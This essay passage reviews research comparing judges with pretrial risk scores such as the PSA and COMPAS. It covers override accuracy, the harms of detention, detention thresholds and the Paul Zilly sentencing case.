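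### Sixty-two judges against one tool

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers could grade the judges on that risk without penalising them for pursuing another legitimate goal, such as punishment. The researchers count a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ends as "misconduct".

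They did not want to count leniency as a mistake, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct in total without necessarily predicting any worse. So they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 go on to misconduct, a rate of 15%. Now take the 80 defendants with the lowest scores instead. If 10 of them would have gone on to misconduct, the tool's rate is 12.5%, and the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse at choosing whom to release. In symbols, the measure for judge *j* is

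Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎

where *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and *s*(*j*) is the score cut-off at which the tool would release the same share of defendants. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but has a higher detention threshold gets a zero. A positive number means that the tool would have chosen better, and a negative number means that the judge did.

The tool did better by an average of 2.4 points, on a misconduct rate of about 16%. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than someone releasing the same number of defendants at random. These detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the headline results are the same in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

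The comparison with random choice is less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the tool. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everybody, 14.7% would have committed misconduct. Among the people they did release, the rate was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the people who stayed in jail were on average slightly less likely to commit misconduct than the people who went home. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the gap could be chance. The 69% is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with about 6 points for the finding about the tool.

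That finding also holds up against several other explanations. The results are similar when Angelova and colleagues count only violent arrests, or weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which suggests the judges weren't just focusing on violence and disregarding missed hearings. They also don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally. The tool wasn't especially sophisticated, either. When the researchers trained a machine-learning model on the same inputs, 95% of the judges did worse than the model.

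### Were the lenient overrides the mistakes?

Angelova and colleagues grade each judge's releases as a whole, so a judge thinking of overriding a harsh recommendation can't infer from the 90% figure that 90% of lenient overrides were wrong, or even that lenient overrides were worse than harsh ones. If a judge releases ten people the tool would jail and jails ten it would release, and the misconduct rate rises as a result, the problem could be releasing the first ten, or jailing the second ten and so removing ten safe people from the released group. The measure captures the combined effect of the two decisions, not how much each contributed.

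Angelova and colleagues report that people released despite a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than people released in line with the tool. Combined with the overall average, this implies rates of roughly 29% and 14%. The tool was right that the people released against its recommendation were riskier, but about seven in ten of them had no misconduct. Most of the misconduct among released defendants involved new arrests rather than missed hearings.

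Whether 29% is low enough to justify release depends on the judge's detention threshold, and the design deliberately leaves that question open. It does cast doubt on a judge's claim to know which of these high scorers are safe, and equally on a strict judge's claim to know which low scorers are dangerous.

We should also be careful about applying the result to other kinds of bail hearing. In this city, judges usually decided from the risk report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing was held over a video link and typically took less than five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never present. The judges had only a little information that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. We can't tell from this study whether a judge who has spent half an hour hearing about a defendant's new job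 and his sister's spare room would do better, or whether the extra detail would provide more opportunities to be misled.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, at similar scores, and for people who looked similar on the facts the tool uses. For example, both groups were much less likely to release someone already on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. The better judges' advantage seems to come from information the tool doesn't use.

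To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the tool's inputs, then estimated how the model's decisions would have turned out. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever they considered beyond those inputs improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by following their own usual habits than by responding to the particulars of each case.

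Some of those details were in the reports. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult, or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, both of which did predict misconduct. The weaker judges also used money bail more, while the better judges used supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more.

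In a survey, the judges ranked the factors behind their decisions to set money bail. The better judges gave more importance than the weaker judges to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less to demographic factors such as race. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 without knowing whether the defendant has $500 does not know whether the decision will lead to release or jail.

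Angelova and colleagues also found that the weaker judges overreacted after hearing a case in which police had arrested a defendant for homicide or another very serious violent crime while he was out awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, even though the new defendants had nothing to do with that defendant and a different judge had usually released him. The better judges' rate did not detectably change. In the shifts after such a case, a low score may be a better guide than the judge's own sense of danger.

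Judges can't tell which group they belong to from their party, sex, years on the bench, or whether they have a law degree or were once a prosecutor, since none of these was related to performance. The only background that mattered was police work, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so their performance was not just luck. A court that kept records could in principle tell its judges how they were doing, but Angelova and colleagues warn that most individual estimates are too noisy to show with confidence how a particular judge performs.

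The "better" group is also larger and less impressive than the 10% in the headline. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so some of them probably did worse. As a group they beat the tool by 1.5 points, while the other judges did worse than it by 3.5 points.

### What happened to people released against the PSA's advice

The Utah experiment lets us look at lenient decisions more directly. Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in which the judge was randomly assigned to see the defendant's PSA report or not. They recorded whether police arrested or cited the defendant within two years for a new offence that can carry jail time. The table shows the share of each group with such an arrest or citation.

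| | PSA recommended release on recognizance | PSA recommended something stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Report not shown, judge released | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Report not shown, judge set cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| Report shown, judge released | 11.8% | 15.9% |
| Report shown, judge set cash bail | 14.8% | 23.9% |

The top right figure covers 253 people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, which would have recommended something stricter. Within two years, 17.4% of them had a new arrest or citation, against 9.8% of people whom both judge and PSA would have released. So the score contained information that the judges had missed or chosen not to act on. When judges saw the report and released 270 people despite its stricter recommendation, the rate was 15.9%, against 11.8% when both favored release. That gap alone could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the first. In both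 groups, more than four in five of the people released when the PSA favored something stricter had no new arrest or citation in two years.

The right-hand column also contains some evidence in the judges' favour. Among people for whom the PSA recommended something stricter, those whom judges released had fewer new arrests than those given cash bail: 17.4% against 23.1% without the report, and 15.9% against 23.9% with it. Some of the people given cash bail presumably spent time in jail, where police could not arrest them on the street, which should have lowered their rate. The judges therefore seem to have released the safer high scorers. The table doesn't show whether they did this using private information or just by noticing that a defendant barely over the threshold has a shorter record than one far over it.

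The experiment also can't show whether any of these decisions was right, because it randomised whether the judge saw the report, not whether the defendant was released. We don't know how many of the 253 would have had a new arrest if the judge had set bail. It could be fewer, the same or more, since bail can prevent some crimes and may contribute to others. The two-year window also extends past many trials, so it includes arrests that no bail decision could have been expected to prevent. Whether 17.4% is too high depends on what rate of new arrests one is willing to accept.

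Imai and colleagues deal with the last problem by varying the weights. They give a new crime after release a weight of 1 and try weights between 0 and 1 for imposing cash bail. Judges who saw the report set cash bail less often, so the more weight one gives to cash bail, the better their decisions look compared with those of judges who didn't see it. For much of that range, the ranking also depends on how one weighs bail that turns out to have been unnecessary. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depends partly on one's values.

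### Dane County, where the tool was harsher

An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, supports the lenient judge more strongly. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the paper. Judges could choose a signature bond, which requires no payment, or a small or large cash bond. As in Utah, whether they saw the PSA was random. The sample was 1,891 cases, and each of the main outcomes occurred for about 30% of defendants.

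Judges who saw the PSA followed it about 70% of the time, but showing it to them made no significant difference to how often they were wrong in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the PSA's recommendations, followed without a judge, would have produced more errors overall than judges working alone. The recommendations were unnecessarily harsh, as they would have produced more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would not have reoffended.

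The two studies reach different results partly because they cover different tools and judges, and partly because they make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues, who found that 90% of judges in one city did worse than the tool, compare judge and tool at the same release rate, so they test who ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the decisions as they stand, so a recommendation can do worse than the judge simply because it is too strict.

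If both kinds of error count equally, a strict recommendation will nearly always produce more errors than a lenient one. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of reoffending, releasing them all produces about 30 errors, and imposing cash bail on them all produces about 70. Bail produces fewer errors only for people whose risk is above 50%. The Dane County result therefore suggests that the local rule attached too harsh an action to the PSA scores, at least to someone who considers an unnecessary cash bond as bad as a new offence. It doesn't show that the scores were bad at telling riskier people from safer ones.

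It matters why a judge thinks a recommendation is too harsh. Some judges may think they can tell that a person is safer than others with the same score, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have been wrong to rely on their own ranking in this way. A judge may instead object to the local rule because its grid is too quick to demand bail from people with that score. Judges in Dane County would have been right to make that objection, given equal weights.

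### The earlier comparisons

A 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on bail in New York City is a major source of the belief that algorithms beat judges. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and, like Angelova and colleagues after them, used differences in leniency between judges to handle the missing outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulation, the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%.

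Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. So a judge who feels that a high score must be wrong because the charge is only shoplifting is reasoning in a way known to lead to errors. The same is true of a judge who dismisses a low score because the charge is frightening.

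The judges in that study never saw the model's predictions, so the study provides little evidence about overrides. Rambachan (2024) later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and concluded that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. That is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% from the other city, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Replacing judges with an algorithm was a clear improvement in the cases where they made systematic mistakes, but replacing them in every case had mixed results that depended on one's policy goals.

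The best-known evidence for the opposite view is a study by Dressel and Farid, also from 2018, in which people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The result weakened claims that COMPAS was sophisticated, but it is weaker support for human judgement because the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which no judge does. Later experiments without this feedback found considerably lower accuracy. The descriptions also left out most of the distractions in a real case file.

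Sentencing is harder to study than bail because risk is only one of the judge's concerns. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends some people for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. Judges who rejected the tool's recommendations had not necessarily misjudged the risk, and the estimate relies on the simplifying assumption that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. We therefore have no sentencing equivalent of the 90% figure from bail, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to sentencing judges.

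### When parole officers override

Parole officers also decide whether to trust a score, and the stakes of a lenient override are lower because the person is already out of prison. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. Each person gets a score from 1 to 10, and the recommended supervision is standard for scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10. The officer can choose a different level.

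Assamidanov and Powell focused on 8,352 people whose scores were near a boundary between levels. Officers gave 1,254 of them more supervision than the score recommended and 941 of them less. Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the tool, 55% of those with harsh overrides and 63% of those with lenient ones. Because people got their officers by chance, the researchers could estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. They found that harsh overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect.

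For leniency, this is mildly encouraging. Officers saved time on 941 people without a detectable increase in crime, though a modest increase could have gone undetected. The result for harsh overrides has two possible explanations. The officers may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores, or closer supervision may help most people near a boundary, in which case choosing people at random would have produced a similar result. The working paper favours the first explanation without ruling out the second. None of this carries over easily to bail, where the harsher option is often jail rather than an extra monthly appointment.

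### The broken leg

The strongest general argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in the 1950s. In his example, a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema almost every Friday. One Friday, we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in its data, but we should obviously ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

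Meehl favoured formulas, and his broken-leg example justifies overriding them in fewer cases than it seems to. A broken leg is easy to verify, bears directly on the outcome, and almost settles the matter by itself. If we changed it to "he seemed a little tired", there would be no case for overriding the formula, although a person who likes to trust their own judgement might not notice the difference. So it matters how often judges have evidence as strong as a broken leg.

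Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, provide a rough way to find out. They studied 22,361 cases heard by 21 magistrates at bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates there choose between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond. For each magistrate, they looked for a small decision tree that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. Each tree was a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, at most five in a row, about things such as age, past warrants and type of charge.

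For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. This is less striking because Manchanda and colleagues had already removed the cases, about 18% of the total, that no good tree could get right. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so always predicting refusal would do quite well overall. When the researchers checked grants and refusals separately, most magistrates still looked fairly predictable. The researchers did not test whether the decisions were good.

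Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the cases in the 18%, and every one had an explanation. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details that were not in the data. Two defendants charged with the same class of family assault got different results because one attack had been much worse. In another case, the defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond.

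That last case is a fairly good broken leg. The court can check it with a phone call, and it removes most of the significance of the missed hearing. (The PSA's rules would not count a hearing missed in custody, so the judge would be correcting the score rather than overruling it.) The assault case is more doubtful. The severity of an attack may be an excellent reason to worry, but it doesn't obviously help predict whether this person will come back to court.

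The 18% figure therefore probably overstates how often broken legs change a decision, because it includes clerical errors and facts that influenced the magistrate without necessarily predicting anything. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, usually after reading only a short report. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the trees modeled magistrates' decisions and did not estimate risk. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of the defendants in those overrides had the equivalent of a broken leg.

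The magistrates' disagreements with each other are another reason for doubt. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. Some of this disagreement must come from different views about how much risk is acceptable. But if magistrates had been responding mainly to rare, decisive facts, they should have agreed on ordinary cases, which lack such facts.

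A real broken leg is still decisive. A judge who has discharge papers showing that the defendant was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing should trust them over any average. The out-of-state address that put off the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city was also a concrete fact that the tool didn't use, but it didn't predict very much.

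## Are mistakes in the harsh direction worse than mistakes in the lenient one?

Few defendants' files contain a fact as decisive as a broken leg, so the judge usually has to act on a probability and will sometimes be wrong. Releasing someone who then commits a robbery is a lenient error. An escalation error makes the outcome harsher than the facts warrant, as when a judge jails someone who would have returned to court and not been rearrested. A false positive, where the tool wrongly classes someone as high risk, becomes an escalation error only when a judge acts on it, and a lenient override can prevent that.

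Judges should arguably take more care to avoid harsh mistakes than lenient ones. If a defendant with a 20% chance of a new arrest is released, he will probably not be arrested again, but if he is jailed, he is certain to lose his liberty. The state would also be taking that liberty from someone no court has convicted. The strength of this argument depends partly on how jail affects people.

### Guilty pleas

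Courts convict people who stay in jail before trial more often than people who go home, but this could be because judges jail the people with more evidence against them. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem the way Angelova and colleagues did, by comparing defendants who happened to get strict or lenient bail judges, here in Philadelphia and Miami. Both courts assigned the trial judge separately, so a defendant with a lenient bail judge was no more likely to get a lenient trial judge.

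*Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), the American Economic Association's short summary of the paper, gives the main results for more than 420,000 defendants. Release after the bail hearing lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mostly because the chance of a guilty plea fell by 10.8 points. These estimates describe defendants whom a strict judge would jail and a lenient one would release, so they fit the defendant in a lenient override better than an average for everyone in jail would.

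The effect of detention on conviction may be somewhat smaller than 14 percentage points. Dobbie and colleagues cite a study by Megan Stevenson, also in Philadelphia, that found 6.6 points, and one by Emily Leslie and Nolan Pope in New York City that found 7 to 13. But all three studies found that detention makes conviction more likely.

Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied 380,689 misdemeanor cases filed in Harris County, Texas, between 2008 and 2013. The average bail was $2,225, and more than half of the defendants were still in jail a week after the hearing. Courts convicted 79% of those detained defendants, compared with 56% of those who had paid bail and gone home.

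Part of that gap existed before anyone was jailed, because those who stayed in jail had longer records and were poorer. The researchers therefore compared people with the same bail amount and similar charges, records and neighbourhoods. They also compared people arrested at times when bail money was easier or harder to get, which is largely a matter of luck. The two methods gave very similar results. Detained people were 25% more likely to be found guilty and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence, and their sentences were nine days longer on average. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Heaton and colleagues put the first two effects at 14 and 17 percentage points.

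Prosecutors routinely offer people in jail on misdemeanor charges probation or a sentence of time already served. Someone who has spent twelve days in jail and has a job to get back to can plead guilty and go home that day, or say he is innocent and stay in jail. A released defendant facing the same charge can turn down the offer and wait to see whether the case fails.

None of these researchers could tell which defendants were guilty, so we can't treat the extra convictions as a count of innocent people convicted. Some of these defendants had presumably done what the police said and, if released, would have escaped conviction only because a witness failed to turn up. Even so, when the evidence against two people is equally strong, the one who is detained is more likely to be convicted, and a bail judge has no authority to punish anyone in this way.

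### Jobs and later crime

Detention also makes people less likely to work later. Dobbie and colleagues matched the court files to tax records and found that release raised the chance of having any formal income in later years by 10.7 percentage points, a 23% increase. The effect seems to come largely from the conviction, which puts employers off. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021) estimates the loss at almost $30,000 per detained person in present value, which counts money lost later as worth less than money lost now. It also reports that poverty rose and employment fell in counties that detained more people, although other causes are harder to rule out when comparing whole counties.

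The evidence on crime is more mixed. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, a 2016 working paper by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, reported that detention reduced both new crime before trial and missed hearings, but had no detectable effect on future crime overall. The published version explains that detention prevented some crime before trial but led to more crime afterwards, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

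Detention's effect on crime looks worse in misdemeanor cases. Heaton and colleagues found that detention reduced crime briefly, but eighteen months after the hearing, detained people had 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanor charges than similar people who were released. One plausible reason for the difference is that misdemeanor cases end quickly, so jail prevents only a few weeks of crime, while the effects of a lost job and a conviction last much longer.

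Dobbie and colleagues also estimated the net benefit of releasing one more borderline defendant at $55,143 to $99,124, taking into account jail costs, the cost of finding people who miss court, future crime and lost earnings. They warn that the estimate leaves out general deterrence, the possibility that strict bail decisions discourage other people from committing crimes. It is also an average, so a judge can't learn much from it about a defendant who has threatened to kill someone.

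### The errors nobody sees

Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, point out that the public hears about a judge's mistake only when a released defendant commits a terrible crime. Newspapers then print his name and the victim's, and people ask why he was free. When a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, there is no event to report, and the defendant can't prove the prediction was wrong because he was in jail. Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail, can't show what he would have done at home.

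This makes courts less likely to notice and correct escalation errors, though it doesn't make any single error worse. A judge who learns only from the mistakes that become visible will learn about released people who should have stayed in jail, but not about jailed people who should have gone home. Over a career, that would make the judge harsher than a full record of both kinds of mistake would justify, even without any fear of blame.

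### How likely must the harm be?

We can make the comparison of the two errors precise. Let a wrongful release cost 1 unit, let a wrongful detention cost *k* units, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the defendant has a probability *p* of doing what the judge fears, then release has an expected cost of *p* and detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*. Detention is the better choice when *p* is larger than (1 − *p*)*k*, which we can rearrange as

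*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

The right-hand side is the detention threshold. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the judge should detain only when the probability is above 91%. The threshold falls to 50% if the two are equally bad, and to 9% if a wrongful detention is a tenth as bad.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about criminal trials, but a judge who borrowed his ratio for bail would hardly ever detain anyone on the basis of a score. Even the worst new-arrest score on the Calaveras grid corresponds to a 53% chance. The defendant with two 4s, at 32%, falls just below the threshold for a judge who thinks a wrongful detention is half as bad as a wrongful release. To justify jailing him, the judge has to think it is less than half as bad. (All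 of these are probabilities of future harm. The law separately sets how strong the proof must be.)

The formula helps show what a decision assumes, but it uses the same *k* for every kind of wrongful release. A missed hearing usually leads to a warrant and a new date, whereas a stabbing can kill someone. So the judge needs a different *k* for each feared event, and must use the probability of that event rather than the 32% chance of any new arrest.

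The assumption that correct decisions do no harm also favours detention. A man who would have been arrested for shoplifting still loses his job if the judge jails him. If we count his loss the same as anyone else's, detention is worthwhile only when *p* > *k*. At *k* = 0.1, the threshold only rises from 9% to 10%. At *k* = 1, the judge would have to be certain. At *k* = 10, the judge should never detain, because jail would do more harm than the offence even if the offence were sure to happen.

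Which version to use depends on whether someone who would have offended if released can fairly object to being jailed in advance. Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that American law requires the judge to count that person's loss in full. Courts may not punish people before trial, so a judge cannot treat a defendant's suffering as deserved.

### A day in jail or a burglary

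To choose a *k*, the judge has to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. Economists often put a dollar value on both, but this can distort the comparison because a rich person can pay more to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare the two directly. A typical question was whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. Stevenson and Mayson wrote in Inquest, an online magazine about incarceration, that two other researchers had devised the same method independently.

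The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. They were also similar among crime victims and people who had been in jail, which is some reassurance that respondents who had never been in jail weren't misjudging how bad it is.

Stevenson and Mayson apply these answers to COMPAS. In one validation study, 2.5% of the people in its highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. To prevent one such offence, a court would have to jail forty people in that group for a month each. To the median respondent, that is as bad as forty aggravated assaults. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detaining people to prevent crime is almost never worthwhile if we value the liberty of defendants and the safety of victims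 by the same standard. They also conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people whose detention would be worthwhile.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the survey's exact figures. Even if the respondents exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, the forty months would still be as bad as four aggravated assaults, and would prevent one violent offence. The figures may well be imprecise, because people can answer odd hypothetical questions carelessly and a median can hide a lot of disagreement. The survey also leaves out wider effects such as fear in a neighbourhood, but these exist on both sides, since jail is expensive and frightens people too.

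### High risk and benefit from detention

The argument so far assumes that detention prevents the feared event. Imai and colleagues, who ran the Utah trial, argue that risk scores generally share this weakness. A score estimates what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, but not what will happen if the judge does something else. They propose a "triage score" that would account for both, but they have not built one.

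For a choice between release without bail and cash bail, they divide defendants into four groups. "Safe" defendants would not be arrested again either way. "Preventable" ones would be arrested only if released without bail, and "hopeless" ones would be arrested whatever the judge did. "Backlash" defendants would be arrested only if the judge set cash bail, perhaps because they spent a few weeks in jail and lost the job that had kept them out of trouble.

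Here is a made-up example with 100 defendants in each of two counties, all with the same risk score.

| | North County | South County |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 | 60 |
| Preventable | 28 | 5 |
| Hopeless | 2 | 25 |
| Backlash | 0 | 10 |
| Arrested if the judge releases everyone without bail | 30 | 30 |
| Arrested if the judge sets cash bail for everyone | 2 | 35 |

A perfectly calibrated tool would give all 200 people a 30% chance of a new arrest. In North County, cash bail would prevent 28 arrests. In South County, it would cause five more arrests than it prevented. The score counts the preventable and hopeless people together. But the benefit of bail is the number of preventable people minus the number of backlash people. Even in North County, where bail works very well, it would be unnecessary for 70 of the 100 people.

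The judge never learns which group a defendant was in. If a defendant has no new arrest after the judge sets bail, he could be safe, in which case bail was pointless, or preventable, in which case it worked. Researchers can't work out the sizes of the groups either, because each defendant gets only one decision. But they can estimate how often people with a given score are arrested after each decision. The difference between the two rates is the benefit the judge needs to know, but most tools report only one of the rates.

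Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay and go home. A defendant held until trial can't commit a crime on the street during that time, so nearly every defendant who would have committed one is preventable. Hopeless and backlash defendants become relevant when we also count crimes committed after release. Dobbie and colleagues' results suggest that preventable and backlash defendants roughly balance over that longer period. If Heaton and colleagues are right about misdemeanors, detention led to more crime than it prevented over eighteen months.

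A defendant who forgets hearings and one who is planning to leave the country may likewise both get a 6 for their risk of missing court. Jail would bring both to court, but a text message reminder might be enough for the forgetful one. The judge should therefore compare jail with the mildest option that would work, not with doing nothing.

### The case for jailing more people

Someone who favours detention can reply that the harm of jail looks certain and the harm of release merely possible only when cases are considered one at a time. If courts release 1,000 people who each have a 7% chance of committing a violent felony, about 70 of them will commit one. The harm to the victims is as real as the harm of jail, and the victims had no hearing beforehand. Release is also a decision by the state, so the judge bears some responsibility for the results even though somebody else committed the crime.

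Moore and colleagues followed more than 15,000 felony defendants whom judges had released in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque. Among those with the highest PSA score and the violence flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge before trial, and 71% faced no new charge. The researchers concluded that rules based on such criteria would jail far too many people who posed no danger. Some broader rules that legislators had proposed, such as detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, would have jailed 20 or more people for each violent felony prevented.

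A spokesperson for the state's governor read the same study differently and pointed to the "nearly 100 victims and families" affected by the new violent felonies. Moore and colleagues accept that these families have every right to ask why the person responsible was free. They compare the families to that of a patient whose doctor missed a disease, but add that we would still want to know how many healthy people a new test would send for treatment.

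Because of selective labels, the 7% could also underestimate the rate for everyone with those scores. Prosecutors had presumably already persuaded judges to detain some of the most dangerous of them.

Supporters of detention also have reasonable grounds to reject the claim that it neither prevents crime nor gets people to court. The Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against incarceration, makes that claim in its *Research roundup* (2024). It relies partly on a study of about 1.5 million jail bookings in Kentucky, in which people held for longer had more new arrests. But the people held for longer may have been riskier to begin with. Dobbie and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient judges deals with that problem better, and it shows that detention reduces crime and missed hearings before trial.

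The hardest question is whether a defendant's suffering should count as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson think the presumption of innocence requires equal weight, but they admit to a strong intuition against this. If a woman credibly reports that her former partner threatened to kill her, it seems unjust to weigh his month in jail against her safety as if they were equally responsible for the danger. A judge who agrees could give the defendant's interests less weight. But for the highest COMPAS group, the harm of the time in jail would outweigh that of a typical violent offence even at a tenth of the usual weight.

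Victims don't necessarily want more people in jail, either. *Americans Favor Expanded Pretrial Release, Limited Use of Jail* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2018) found that people worried about defendants who might flee or become violent, and much less about missed court dates or marijuana use. Support for using jail less before trial was consistently high in households that included a crime victim.

### Which offences justify detention?

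Both sides can be right, because they tend to have different offences in mind. The table below shows the thresholds for jailing someone for a month. For the first three offences, *k* comes from Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent. The last two rows are assumptions for illustration, including that a killing is as bad as 50 years in jail.

| Feared offence | *k* | Threshold if only wrongful detentions count as a cost | Threshold if every detention counts as a cost |
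|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 30 | 97% | never detain |
| Robbery | 10 | 91% | never detain |
| Aggravated assault | 1 | 50% | only if certain |
| An attack ten times as bad as a month in jail | 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| Killing | 1/600 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The probability in each case is the chance that the defendant would commit that offence during the month and that jail would prevent it.

For burglary and robbery, the opponents of detention have a much stronger argument. No score comes close to a 91% chance of a robbery within a month, and a judge would have to reject the survey answers almost entirely to get a low threshold. The argument probably also holds for most missed hearings, which do less harm than a burglary. A lenient override is therefore easy to defend when the high score reflects a risk of property crime or forgotten court dates.

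Supporters of detention are right that even a small chance of a killing can justify jail. If a judge has good reason to think there is a 1% chance that a defendant will kill his former partner this month, the expected harm of releasing him far outweighs the harm of jailing him, unless something milder would keep her safe. But a general risk score can't establish that 1% chance. People in the highest COMPAS group have a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for any violent offence within a month, and the risk of killing alone would justify detaining them only if at least one in fifteen of those offences were killings. The true share seems to be far lower. The judge would need specific evidence, such as a recent threat and a gun, and in such a case the score might well be low.

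The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the New Mexico defendants with the top score and the violence flag would each wait six months for trial. Preventing one violent felony would mean jailing about fourteen of them, for a total of roughly seven years. Some people would accept that to prevent a rape but not a robbery in which nobody was hurt, and the flag does not distinguish between the two.

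An escalation error doesn't always involve jail. An unnecessary monthly phone call is also harsher than the facts warrant, but it burdens the defendant so little that *k* is close to zero, and even a modest risk could justify requiring calls if they work. A judge who finds a score too harsh therefore has much less reason to resist it when the grid recommends check-ins than when it recommends detention or cash bail the defendant can't pay.

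## How does a harsh score change what judges do?

A risk score is meant only to help a judge estimate what the defendant will do, but a harsh score can also change the decision without improving that estimate. One way is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards the first number they see, even if the number is meaningless. A score may also draw the judge's attention to risk and away from aims such as fitting the punishment to the offence. It also affects how much blame the judge can expect if a released defendant commits a crime.

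### Paul Zilly's sentence

In February 2013 Paul Zilly, who had a long-standing drug problem, appeared for sentencing in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools (ProPublica, *Machine Bias*, 2016). His lawyer had agreed to a deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision. But the judge, James Babler, had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which were high for violent crime and medium for reoffending in general. He said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal, and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

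A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of a court relying on it alone. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

Judge Babler said that he would have rejected the deal for one year in jail even without the score, and that the score accounted for six months of the two-year prison sentence he imposed. His account may not be reliable. People are often poor at working out what they would have decided without a piece of information, and he spoke just after one of the tool's creators had warned against relying on it.

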